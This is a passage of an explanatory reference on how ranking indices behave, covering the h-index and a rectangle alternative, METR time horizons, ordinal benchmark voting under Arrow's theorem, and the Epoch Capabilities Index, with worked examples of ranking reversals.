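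- One more paper with exactly f citations does not raise the index.
- Extra citations to a single paper, however many, raise the index by at most one.
- If the scientist publishes a paper with f citations and then every paper gains at least one citation, the index rises.

Only the h-index satisfies all three axioms. If we start with no papers, the third axiom gives an index of at least 1 to one paper with one citation, at least 2 to two papers with two citations each, and so on. So a scientist with h papers of h citations each scores at least h. The second axiom implies that a scientist with only h papers can't score more than h, because each paper's citations add at most one to the index. The first implies that any number of further papers with h citations each add nothing.

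The second axiom expresses Hirsch's wish to limit the effect of big hits. The first, which Bouyssou and Marchant thought a university president could not judge, makes reversals unavoidable. It implies that a paper with ten citations is worth nothing to a scientist whose index is ten. If common-addition independence also held, a paper worth nothing to one scientist would be worth nothing to every scientist, even a beginner with no other papers. The same argument applies to any number of citations, so all papers would be worthless.

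### Balance and independence

Freixas and colleagues call the failure of independence a "predictable and natural conflict between properties". A scientist may have too few papers or too few citations per paper to reach a higher h-index, and the same new paper may make up for one shortage but not the other. Suppose one scientist has three papers with 20 citations each and another has twelve papers with 4 each, so their h-indices are 3 and 4. Both then publish three papers with 10 citations each. The first scientist's h-index rises to 6, because all six papers have at least 10 citations. The second's stays at 4, because only three of the fifteen papers have more than 4 citations. Merging the records of a department's members can make up for shortages in the same way, which is why the h-index also violates part-whole consistency.

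Counting pairs of shoes can produce a similar reversal, and nobody would call the count inconsistent. Someone with six left shoes and two right ones has two pairs, and someone with three of each has three pairs. If both get four more right shoes, the first has six pairs and the second still has three.

The comparison works only if papers and citations have little value without each other, like left and right shoes. This is hard to believe if the index is meant to measure a scientist's contribution to science, because a useful paper is just as useful when its author has written nothing else. It is easier to believe if the index is meant to judge the scientist. Freixas and colleagues mention that a scientist's few highly cited papers may owe their success to a distinguished coauthor, such as a thesis adviser. Further successes with other coauthors make that explanation less likely, so a paper's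 value as evidence depends on the rest of the scientist's record.

Counting the papers with at least 20 citations would achieve much of what Hirsch wanted without reversals. But a fixed threshold of 20 would leave many beginners with zero. The h-index has a rising threshold, so a university that accepts its reversals can use a single scale for all stages of a career, from beginners to Nobel laureates.

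### The 45-degree line

One can want balance and still object to how the h-index measures it. The index is the side length of the largest square that fits under the citation curve, so it treats one paper as equal to one citation. Freixas and colleagues see no reason to equate the two. Waltman and van Eck had similarly noted that the index could just as well require 2h citations per paper.

The choice affects people in fields with different publishing habits. Freixas and colleagues compare two hypothetical algebraic topologists. C's papers have 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 6, 4 and 2 citations, and D's have 24, 22, 20, 11 and 2. They then move both people to finite combinatorics, where papers are shorter and more numerous, by replacing each paper with three copies of it.

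Their alternative uses the largest rectangle under the curve instead of the largest square. It multiplies each position k in the list of papers by the citations of the kth paper, then takes the square root of the largest product. For D, the largest rectangle is three papers by 20 citations, which gives √60, or about 7.7.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| h-index in topology | 6 | 4 |
| h-index in combinatorics | 8 | 11 |
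| Rectangle index in topology | 6 | 7.7 |
| Rectangle index in combinatorics | 10.4 | 13.4 |

The h-index reverses C and D, but the rectangle index keeps their order because tripling the width of every rectangle triples every area. Freixas and colleagues took the idea from the mathematician John Nash's solution to how two people should divide the gains from a bargain. Nash's solution also picks the corner of a largest rectangle, and it doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's benefit.

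They characterise the rectangle index by six axioms:

- Monotonicity: more papers or citations never lower the index.
- Symmetry: exchanging the roles of papers and citations leaves the index unchanged, so one paper with five citations scores the same as five papers with one each.
- Strong scale invariance: multiplying all citation counts in two records by the same whole number, or copying every paper equally often, leaves the ratio of their indices unchanged.
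- Max-boundedness: take two records and build a third by choosing the higher citation count at each position. The third record scores no more than the better of the two.
- Weak responsiveness: two papers with two citations each score more than one paper with one citation.
- Linear growth: at constant rates of publication and citation, the index grows in almost a straight line.

The original h-index satisfies all of these except scale invariance, so the 45-degree line is all that separates the two indices.

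The rectangle index removes the reversal in two of Waltman and van Eck's three examples. When X and Y each repeat their own record, their largest rectangles go from 108 and 105 to 216 and 210, so X stays ahead. The research groups also keep their order, with 126 against 120 after pooling. But when X and Y write two joint papers, their largest rectangles go from 25 and 24 to 35 and 36, and Y overtakes X. Changing the shape therefore removes reversals caused by copying a whole record, but not those caused by adding the same papers to two different records.

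The 45-degree line also disadvantages some scientists more than others. Nash had about 21,690 citations on Google Scholar in August 2022, over 20,000 of them from two papers. The square that determines Nash's h-index contained 0.56% of the total. Freixas and colleagues also report that Fenner and others analyzed some 90,000 Google Scholar profiles and 99 Nobel laureates. The h-index correlated highly with the index based on the largest rectangle, but that rectangle was clearly taller than wide for 53% of the scholars and 80% of the laureates. The square therefore tends to disadvantage scientists with a few influential papers the most.

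However, removing the line weakens the reward for balance. In an example from Levene and colleagues, one researcher has a single paper with 100 citations, another has ten papers with 10 each, and a third has a hundred papers with 1 each. The rectangle index gives all three a score of 10, although Hirsch designed the h-index to rank the second researcher highest. Freixas and colleagues recommend disallowing rectangles with extreme proportions, but choosing what counts as extreme is as arbitrary as choosing the original line.

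### METR's time horizon

The closest AI counterpart to the h-index is the time horizon, published by the research non-profit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed at a chosen rate. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, or estimates how long they would take. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. In a research note from March, METR (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as

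p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a human time t, and T is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR's standard method estimates T and β separately for each model. The horizon at success rate q is T × (1/q − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is T × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a small β has a flat curve, and its 80% horizon is far below its 50% horizon.

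In December 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's first estimate and 2 hours 53 minutes in the table that METR (2026) published in January. Opus 4.5 therefore ranks above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 50% and below it at 80%. The table below shows the success rates these horizons imply, calculated for this reference from the formula and the later estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

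| Human working time | Opus 4.5 | Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 49 minutes | 74% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 57% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 30% |

The curves cross at about 74% success, at a task length of about 49 minutes, or 46 minutes with the first estimate for Codex-Max. Codex-Max ranks first at success rates above that point, and Opus 4.5 ranks first at rates below it.

A success rate can be chosen on better grounds than the angle of Hirsch's line, because it can be based on what failures cost the user. If a failed task costs as much as a successful one brings in, giving the model a task is profitable when it succeeds more than half the time, so the 50% horizon marks the limit of the tasks worth giving it. If a failure costs four times as much as a success brings in, the 80% horizon marks that limit. Two users whose failures cost different amounts relative to their gains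 can therefore rank the models differently and both be right.

### Is the reversal real?

The estimates are too uncertain to show that these two models change places. In METR's January table, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5 and from 81 to 411 for Codex-Max. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models, so the five-minute gap between the models' 80% horizons (27 and 32 minutes) probably means little.

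METR explained the reversal by saying that Opus 4.5 has a flatter curve because it does relatively well on long tasks. But a few careless failures on very short tasks can also flatten a curve. The formula predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so the failures change the whole curve, lowering the 80% horizon and raising the 50% horizon. METR's March note shows this with Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A model with strictly better results than Opus 4.6 would have ranked below it at 50%. By contrast, an improvement in a scientist's citation record never lowers the h-index.

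METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too flat. The correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and the December figures for Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max predate it. An earlier revision in January added 73 tasks, removed 15, and moved the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR re-estimated 14 models, and the seven with both old and new figures in its January table stayed in the same order.

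Estimating a separate slope for every model may not be worthwhile. When METR tested several kinds of curve on tasks left out of the fitting, a logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian compared shared and separate slopes on 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better on 11. If all models have the same β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for each of them, so their order cannot depend on the success rate, and the reversal between Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max would disappear. The true slopes may still differ, but these results suggest that the data are too limited to measure the difference.

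Opus 4.6 has the same flat curve as its predecessor. METR's March figures imply that the model's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon becomes roughly 1 hour 36 minutes and the 50% horizon 8 hours 20 minutes. The uncertainty has also grown. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's 50% horizon, which is wide because the suite has few tasks long enough to challenge it. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).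 More long tasks should make it easier to tell whether a flat curve reflects real strength on long work.

### Giving both models the same new results

The two models switch order between 50% and 80% because the ranking depends on the threshold. Neither model gained any results, and only the required success rate changed. The order of two scientists can change in much the same way if the h-index requires 2h citations per paper instead of h. Separately, a constructed example shows that time horizons can also violate common-addition independence when each model has its own slope.

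Suppose two models attempt ten tasks that take people 15 minutes and ten that take 4 hours, all weighted equally. With only two task lengths, each model's fitted curve passes exactly through its two success rates. The evaluators then add ten more 15-minute tasks, and both models succeed on all of them.

| | 15-minute tasks | 4-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 h 51 min |
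| Model B, before | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 h 38 min |
| Model A, after | 19 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 2 h 9 min |
| Model B, after | 17 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 2 h 22 min |

B overtakes A on the time horizon, although both gained the same ten successes. This happens because B's curve is flatter, so raising its left end moves its 50% crossing point further right than A's, which has nothing to do with balance. The time horizon uses a fixed success rate, while the h-index uses a rising threshold, so the argument of Freixas and colleagues doesn't justify this reversal.

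A shared slope prevents the reversal. If β is the same for all models, each model's best-fitting T is the one at which the predicted number of successes equals the actual number. A larger T always means more predicted successes, so the model with more successes has the longer horizon. A has 12 successes to B's 11 before the tasks are added and 22 to 21 afterwards, so it stays ahead. This holds whenever both models attempt the same tasks and the old tasks keep their relative weights. METR gives a task less weight when the suite contains more tasks like it, so adding tasks to an existing group could still reverse the order, as adding a second maths benchmark did in the index with fixed category weights.

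When all models share a slope, the time horizon therefore ranks them exactly as a weighted average of their success rates does, and converts the result into hours. It avoids these reversals because it no longer distinguishes a model that is unusually good at long tasks from one that is unusually reliable on short ones.

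## The view that only the order of models on each benchmark should count

An additive index lets a gain on one benchmark make up for a loss on another, so it has to compare points on different benchmarks. Many evaluators doubt that such comparisons mean anything. HELM Lite, a leaderboard from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored exam questions by the share a model got right and translations by BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, called averaging such different metrics dubious and ranked models by mean win rate instead.

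If points on different benchmarks are not comparable, we can still say which model did better on each one. Zhang and Hardt therefore treat each benchmark as a voter whose ballot ranks the models but doesn't record how far apart they are.

Another argument for this view is that order may be more reliable than scores. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, cite earlier work in which models' accuracy shifted on new test sets but their order stayed stable. They also point out that replacing some of a benchmark's correct answers with random ones changes every model's accuracy but preserves their order. They accept that converting scores to ranks loses information, but think the gain in reliability is worth it.

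### Three ways to count the votes

With m models and n benchmarks, a model's mean win rate is its number of wins divided by n(m − 1). Zhang and Hardt divide by nm instead, which makes every rate a little lower but doesn't change the order of the models.

The Borda count gives the same order because a model's points on a benchmark equal the number of models it beats there. The two rules can differ only when models tie, because a Borda count may split the points between tied models, while the other rule counts only wins.

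Pairwise majority compares models two at a time and ranks one above the other if it scores higher on more benchmarks. In the small score matrix with maths, coding and law, B beats A in coding and law, and both beat C in maths and law. The ranking is therefore B, A, C, the same as by mean win rate.

When no scores are missing, pairwise majority meets all four requirements set out at the start. If two models tie on a benchmark, neither gets a win. If one model has more wins than another on the coding benchmarks and also on the science benchmarks, it has more wins on the two sets combined. Other models' scores don't affect the comparison, and changing a benchmark's unit doesn't change which model scored higher. But pairwise majority sometimes fails to produce a ranking, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Mean win rate always produces a ranking, but it violates IIA.

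Zhang and Hardt found mean win rate in the original HELM, in HEIM, which tests image generators, and in BigCode's leaderboard for programming models. Newer HELM leaderboards have dropped it. Stanford CRFM ranked models by mean score on a leaderboard for long documents in September 2025 and in *HELM Arabic* (2025) that December. It did not explain the change in either announcement. The software behind all of these leaderboards has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. MTEB, a benchmark for the numerical representations of text used in search, moved in the opposite direction. Zhang and Hardt listed it in 2024 among benchmarks that average scores, and Gordienko and colleagues now list it as using the Borda count.

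### One leaderboard, counted both ways

The long-document leaderboard has eleven models and five tasks, so each model takes part in 50 comparisons. The table shows the five models with the highest mean scores. The last column was counted for this reference from the published scores.

| | One-step questions | Multi-step questions | Quiz on a novel | Summary of a novel | Finding an earlier reply | Mean score | Wins |
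|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 | 34 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 | 35 |

Llama 4 Maverick is fifth by mean score and second by wins. GPT-4.1 mini leads it by nine points on multi-step questions, which gives GPT-4.1 mini four extra wins. Maverick leads GPT-4.1 mini by only seven points on the quiz, but gets six extra wins there because more models score between the two.

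Maverick leads Gemini 2.0 Flash only because of a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Maverick and Flash each beat the other on two tasks and tie on the fifth. They also have the same number of wins against every other model except Flash Lite, which Maverick beats on all five tasks and Flash beats on four. Without Flash Lite, they would tie at 30 wins each. GPT-4.1 mini and Palmyra X5 are tied at 32 wins, but removing one other model can put either ahead. Palmyra leads 29 to 28 if only Amazon's Nova Premier is removed, and GPT-4.1 mini leads 29 to 28 if only Llama 4 Scout is removed.

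### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

One might hope for a better ordinal rule, which always gives a ranking and never lets a third model interfere. Arrow's theorem rules this out. In Zhang and Hardt's version, no rule that turns the models' orders on each task into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- Non-dictatorship: there is no single task whose order always prevails, whatever happens on the others.
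- Pareto efficiency: a model that ranks above another on every task ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if two models compare in the same way on every task in two lists of models, their overall order is the same in both lists.
- Universality: there are at least three tasks, and the rule works for every list of three or more models and every combination of orders that the tasks could produce.

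Arrow's version of IIA keeps the list of candidates fixed and lets voters change their minds about candidates other than the two being compared. *Journal ranking should depend on the level of aggregation* (Csató, 2019) distinguishes this from changing the list itself. Changes to the list are the practical worry for leaderboards, but Arrow's theorem covers them too. If removing models never changed the order of those that remain, we could remove all but two and those two would keep their order. That order could then depend only on how the two compare with each other, as Arrow requires.

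The theorem is easy to prove for three models and three tasks if the rule treats all tasks alike and all models alike. Under IIA, the order of two models then depends only on how many tasks each wins. The proof considers the case where one model beats another on two of the three tasks.

Suppose first that the model with two wins ranks higher. If the tasks order the models as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tasks to one, so no ranking is possible. If the model with one win ranks higher, the same cycle runs in reverse. The only other option is a tie. But if the tasks order the models as ABC, ACB and BAC, then A ties with B and B ties with C, so A must tie with C. This violates Pareto efficiency, because A is above C on every task. Arrow's full theorem drops the assumption of equal treatment and shows that the only remaining rules let one task determine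 the result.

Mean win rate violates IIA, and pairwise majority does not always produce a ranking. The theorem does not cover the plain average, which uses more than the order of the models and therefore depends on the units of the scores.

### Nine tasks and a fourth model

Zhang and Hardt use a small example to show how mean win rate violates IIA. The example compares three models on nine tasks, then adds a fourth model. The table lists the models from best to worst.

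| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 tasks | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 tasks | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 start with ten wins each, and model 3 has seven. No task changes its order of these three when model 4 arrives. Yet model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, so model 2 is alone in first place. (In Zhang and Hardt's units these are rates of 19/36 and 16/36. The paper prints 17/36 for model 1, which seems to be a slip and doesn't affect the order.)

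Adding model 4 breaks the tie because the difference in win counts between two models depends on how many others rank between them. Model 1 is one place above model 2 on six tasks. Without model 4, model 2 is two places above model 1 on the other three, so the two models tie. Model 4 ranks between them on those three tasks, which widens the gap to three places and puts model 2 three wins ahead. Model 4 is worse than model 2 on every task, so a developer could improve a model's ranking by listing an inferior version of it.

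Adding model 4 only breaks a tie in this example, but with one more task it can reverse the order. If a tenth task gives the same order as the first four, model 1 leads by 12 wins to 11 before model 4 is added and trails by 19 to 21 afterwards.

Pairwise majority does no better with the original nine tasks, because it produces a cycle. Model 1 beats model 2 on six of them, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

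### When the orders are regular

*Beyond Arrow*, by Gordienko and colleagues, replies that it is unreasonable to demand universality for benchmarks. Universality requires a rule to handle every possible combination of orders, but real measurements follow patterns. For instance, larger models tend to be more accurate and slower. Pairwise majority always satisfies IIA, and if the orders are regular enough, it also always produces a ranking.

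The voters in their study are metrics such as accuracy, response time and answer length, not benchmarks, and there is a separate election for each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The mathematics is the same for any kind of voter, but the frequencies they report may not hold for benchmarks.

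They study three kinds of regularity.

**Single-peaked orders** require that the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric has one best model and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. On questions about human aging, a newer GPT-4 is the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and an older GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. These orders are single-peaked if the older GPT-4 is placed in the middle of the line. Majority voting ranks the older GPT-4 first, then GPT-3.5, then the newer GPT-4.

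This condition prevents cycles because, of any three models, no metric ranks the one in the middle of the line last. If B is between A and C, one possible cycle would have A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But every metric that ranks A above B must also rank B above C, since B is not last, and so it ranks A above C. If A beats B, most metrics rank A above B, so most also rank A above C, and C cannot beat A. A cycle in the other direction is impossible for the same reason.

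**Group-separable orders.** Every set of three or more models must split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better. Among any three models, one is therefore never ranked in the middle. This rules out the cycle ABC, BCA, CAB, in which each model is in the middle once. The condition is plausible when some models are both less accurate and slower than the rest.

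With **distance-restricted orders**, any two metrics can disagree about only a limited number of pairs of models. The guarantee holds only if that limit is one. All disagreements then concern the same two neighbouring models, and a single disputed pair cannot produce a cycle.

Under any of these conditions, majority voting gives a complete ranking that satisfies non-dictatorship, Pareto efficiency and IIA. The first two conditions also require an odd number of metrics, because an even number can produce ties that don't fit into a ranking. Adding a model can break the conditions, but the existing models stay in the same order, and the only risk is a cycle that involves the new model.

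### How regular are real results?

Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of three metrics on HELM's MMLU results and found at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Adding one model to the original 15 made at least two of them change places in 44 subjects, including world history, where the sixteenth model reversed the order of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5.

These figures count subjects with at least one failure, so they are a poor guide to how often a particular comparison fails. To measure this, the study combined 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of three to six metrics, for a total of 3,486 settings. The orders were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings (41%), group-separable on all subjects in 1,208, and distance-restricted on all subjects in 461. At least one of the three conditions held on all subjects in 1,620 settings.

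When all the metrics measured accuracy, the orders were single-peaked throughout in 411 of 415 settings. This is the least important case, because the four accuracy metrics differ only in how much stray text or formatting they allow and so are bound to agree. When time or length was included, the share of settings with single-peaked orders fell to a third. Breaking ties at random instead of alphabetically also lowered the overall share, from 41% to 30%.

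Most of the model sets are also small, and with only three models, even random orders are often regular. The next table shows how often pairwise majority gave a proper ranking on a single subject, whether or not any of the three conditions held.

| | HELM's MMLU results | Random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 models, 3 metrics | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 models, 3 metrics | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 models, 3 metrics | 80.0% | 14.2% |
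| 9 models, 4 metrics | 58.5% | 0.03% |
| All settings | 93.7% | 66.6% |

Real results are therefore far more regular than chance, but the success rate falls as the list of models grows, and public leaderboards often have dozens. Results were less regular in a comparison of seven older machine-learning methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time. Only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, although 40 still gave a proper majority ranking.

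When there is no proper ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other. One existed for 61 of those 80 datasets. When there is none, they recommend publishing a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This is sensible for someone choosing a model, but a leaderboard also has to rank the models within the shortlist. It could use Kemeny's rule, which always returns a ranking and matches the majority's ranking whenever a strict one exists. *Metritocracy* (2025) mentions a proposal by Colombo and colleagues to approximate Kemeny's rule with the Borda count. By Arrow's theorem, neither rule can satisfy IIA.

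The guarantees also cover only one subject at a time. Gordienko and colleagues combine the 57 subject rankings in a second step, using a kind of median ranking, and their theorems don't show that this step satisfies IIA.

Benchmarks may agree with each other more than metrics do, because a model that is good at one exam is usually good at others, while accuracy trades off against speed. But even five tasks can produce pairwise results that no ranking can reproduce. On the long-document leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats GPT-4.1 mini by three tasks to two, and GPT-4.1 mini beats Palmyra X5 by three to two, yet Palmyra X5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tie.

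### The size of a lead

The main objection to ordinal rules is that they ignore how far apart the models are. A model could improve from 61 to 89 in maths and gain nothing if no other model scored in between, while a negligible difference can count as a full win. On the task of finding an earlier reply, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.216, Llama 4 Maverick 0.215 and GPT-4.1 0.214. Stanford CRFM used only 100 examples per task, so a repeat of the test could easily put these three in a different order. Each swap would move a win from one model to another but would barely change the models' average scores.

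This weakens the argument that order is more reliable than scores. Large gaps in accuracy probably survive a change of test set, but small ones may not, and an ordinal rule treats both the same. Gordienko and colleagues tested this by repeatedly resampling the MMLU questions and recalculating accuracy, time and length. When the original majority vote gave a proper ranking, the winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

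Mean win rate partly reflects the size of a lead, because more models usually fall within a large lead than a small one. But this depends on which other models are included, so adding a model can change the measured gap between two others. Pairwise majority compares each pair without reference to other models and so satisfies IIA, but it treats a lead of one place on a benchmark the same as a lead of twenty. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the related drawback that a mean win rate means nothing without the full list of models compared.

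Ghosh and colleagues treat each test question as a voter, which keeps the election but still counts the size of a lead. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong and all models answer the same questions. Questions that two models both get right, or both get wrong, don't separate them, so the majority favours whichever model gets more of the remaining questions right. That model also has more correct answers in total. The majority ranking is therefore the same as the ranking by overall accuracy, and cycles are impossible.

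If each benchmark in the small score matrix had 100 such questions and each question had one vote, A would rank first, with 192 correct answers to B's 174. B ranks first when the three benchmarks are the voters. Both results come from majority voting, so treating the comparison as an election doesn't settle whether the size of a lead should count. Someone still has to decide whether to give a vote to each benchmark or to each question.

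## The view that ability should be estimated from all results together

Averages and vote counts are easiest to defend when every model has taken the same tests. Otherwise, a model's average depends on both its ability and the difficulty of its tests.

In a constructed example, model B is slightly better than model A on both easy tests (92 to 90) and hard tests (42 to 40). A has taken four easy tests and one hard one. B has taken one of those easy tests, the same hard test and three other hard ones.

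| | Easy tests | Hard tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 40 | 80 |
| Model B | 92 | 42, 42, 42, 42 | 52 |

A leads by 28 points, although B did better on both of the tests they share.

Comparing the two only on shared tests would put B ahead by 67 to 65. But this discards most of the results, and models released a few years apart may share no test that separates them. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, with the best models scoring close to the maximum. Ho and colleagues give examples of tests that are too hard or too easy to show which of two models is better. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

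A fitted scale addresses both problems by estimating each test's difficulty from the results of all the models that took it. A score of 42 on a hard test can then indicate more ability than a score of 80 on an easy one. If we fit the simplest such scale to the example, B is ahead by about 0.1 units of ability, or about two and a half percentage points on a test that both models get half right. The six tests that only one of the models took don't affect this result, because one model's score isn't enough to estimate a test's difficulty. They become useful once other models have taken them too.

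### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index rests on one formula, which Ho and colleagues took over in spirit from the theory of exam scoring. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the prediction is 50%. A steep slope means scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability, as they do when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. METR's time horizon uses the same S-shaped curve but gives each model its own slope, so the curves of two models can cross. Here each benchmark has its own slope instead, so the formula predicts that the more able model does better on every benchmark.

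Before fitting, Epoch AI converts all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the score expected from random guessing becomes zero, so 70% on a test with four options per question becomes 60%. Epoch AI also lowers the maximum when a known share of a benchmark's questions is faulty. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% on its three easier tiers, so 40% there becomes 70%. If evaluators have run a model with several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, the index uses its highest score on each benchmark, which is meant to capture what the model can do at its best. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which favours models that evaluators have run in more settings.

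Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares, which chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, and added a small penalty for extreme values. For the current index, Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead describes a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's ability and reports the mean. The fit treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because ability is hard to estimate from scores near either end. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 52% takes 0.08 units of ability, while going from 96% to 98% takes 0.7. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a score as a measurement with an error bar that depends on where the model sits on the curve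 relating ability to score.

The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives predicted scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The published index stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine the distances on such a scale, as they do for IQ. This is a problem for claims about how far ahead a model is, but stretching and shifting the scale can't change which model is ahead.

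The index comes with 90% intervals. These were the top four models in Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026.

| | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The intervals are about six points wide, and only 1.4 points separate first place from fourth. Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie, since an error in estimating a benchmark's difficulty affects every model that took it and partly cancels out when those models are compared. Still, the intervals are too wide to rank these four with confidence. Some intervals are also very lopsided. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is estimated at 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8.

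### How other models can change the order

Exam researchers call the formula the two-parameter logistic model, and usually fit it by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose that every model takes the same benchmarks and that each benchmark has the same number of questions. If s₁ to sₙ are a model's actual scores and p₁ to pₙ its predicted ones, its estimated ability is the one at which

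α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ = α₁p₁ + … + αₙpₙ

The right-hand side rises with ability, so the model with the larger slope-weighted sum of scores ranks higher. Difficulties don't affect the order, because they appear only in the predictions and are the same for every model.

In a constructed example, model A scores 80 and 50 on two benchmarks and model B scores 60 and 68.

| | Slopes 1 and 1 | Slopes 1 and 1.2 |
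|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 + 50 = 130 | 80 + 60 = 140 |
| Model B | 60 + 68 = 128 | 60 + 81.6 = 141.6 |

A leads when the slopes are equal, and B leads once the second slope is more than about 1.11 times the first.

The slopes depend on the results of all the models on the list. Suppose the list contains many other models, half of which score 73 on both benchmarks and half 27 on both. The two benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones equally well, so their slopes are equal and A ranks above B. The evaluators then add the same number of models again, which score either 73 on the first benchmark and 80 on the second, or 27 and 20. The second benchmark now separates models more sharply, so its slope rises to about 1.2 times that of the first. B overtakes A although neither has a new result, so the fitted scale violates IIA.

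A defender can reply that this reversal is reasonable. The new models' results are evidence that the second benchmark is a better guide to ability, so it should count for more. Similarly, an examiner may want to reduce the weight of a question that doesn't distinguish good students from weak ones. This reply is convincing if the slope measures how much a benchmark reveals about ability in general, but less so if the slope depends on which models the evaluators happened to include. A list full of small open models, for example, may give different slopes from a list of the leading ones.

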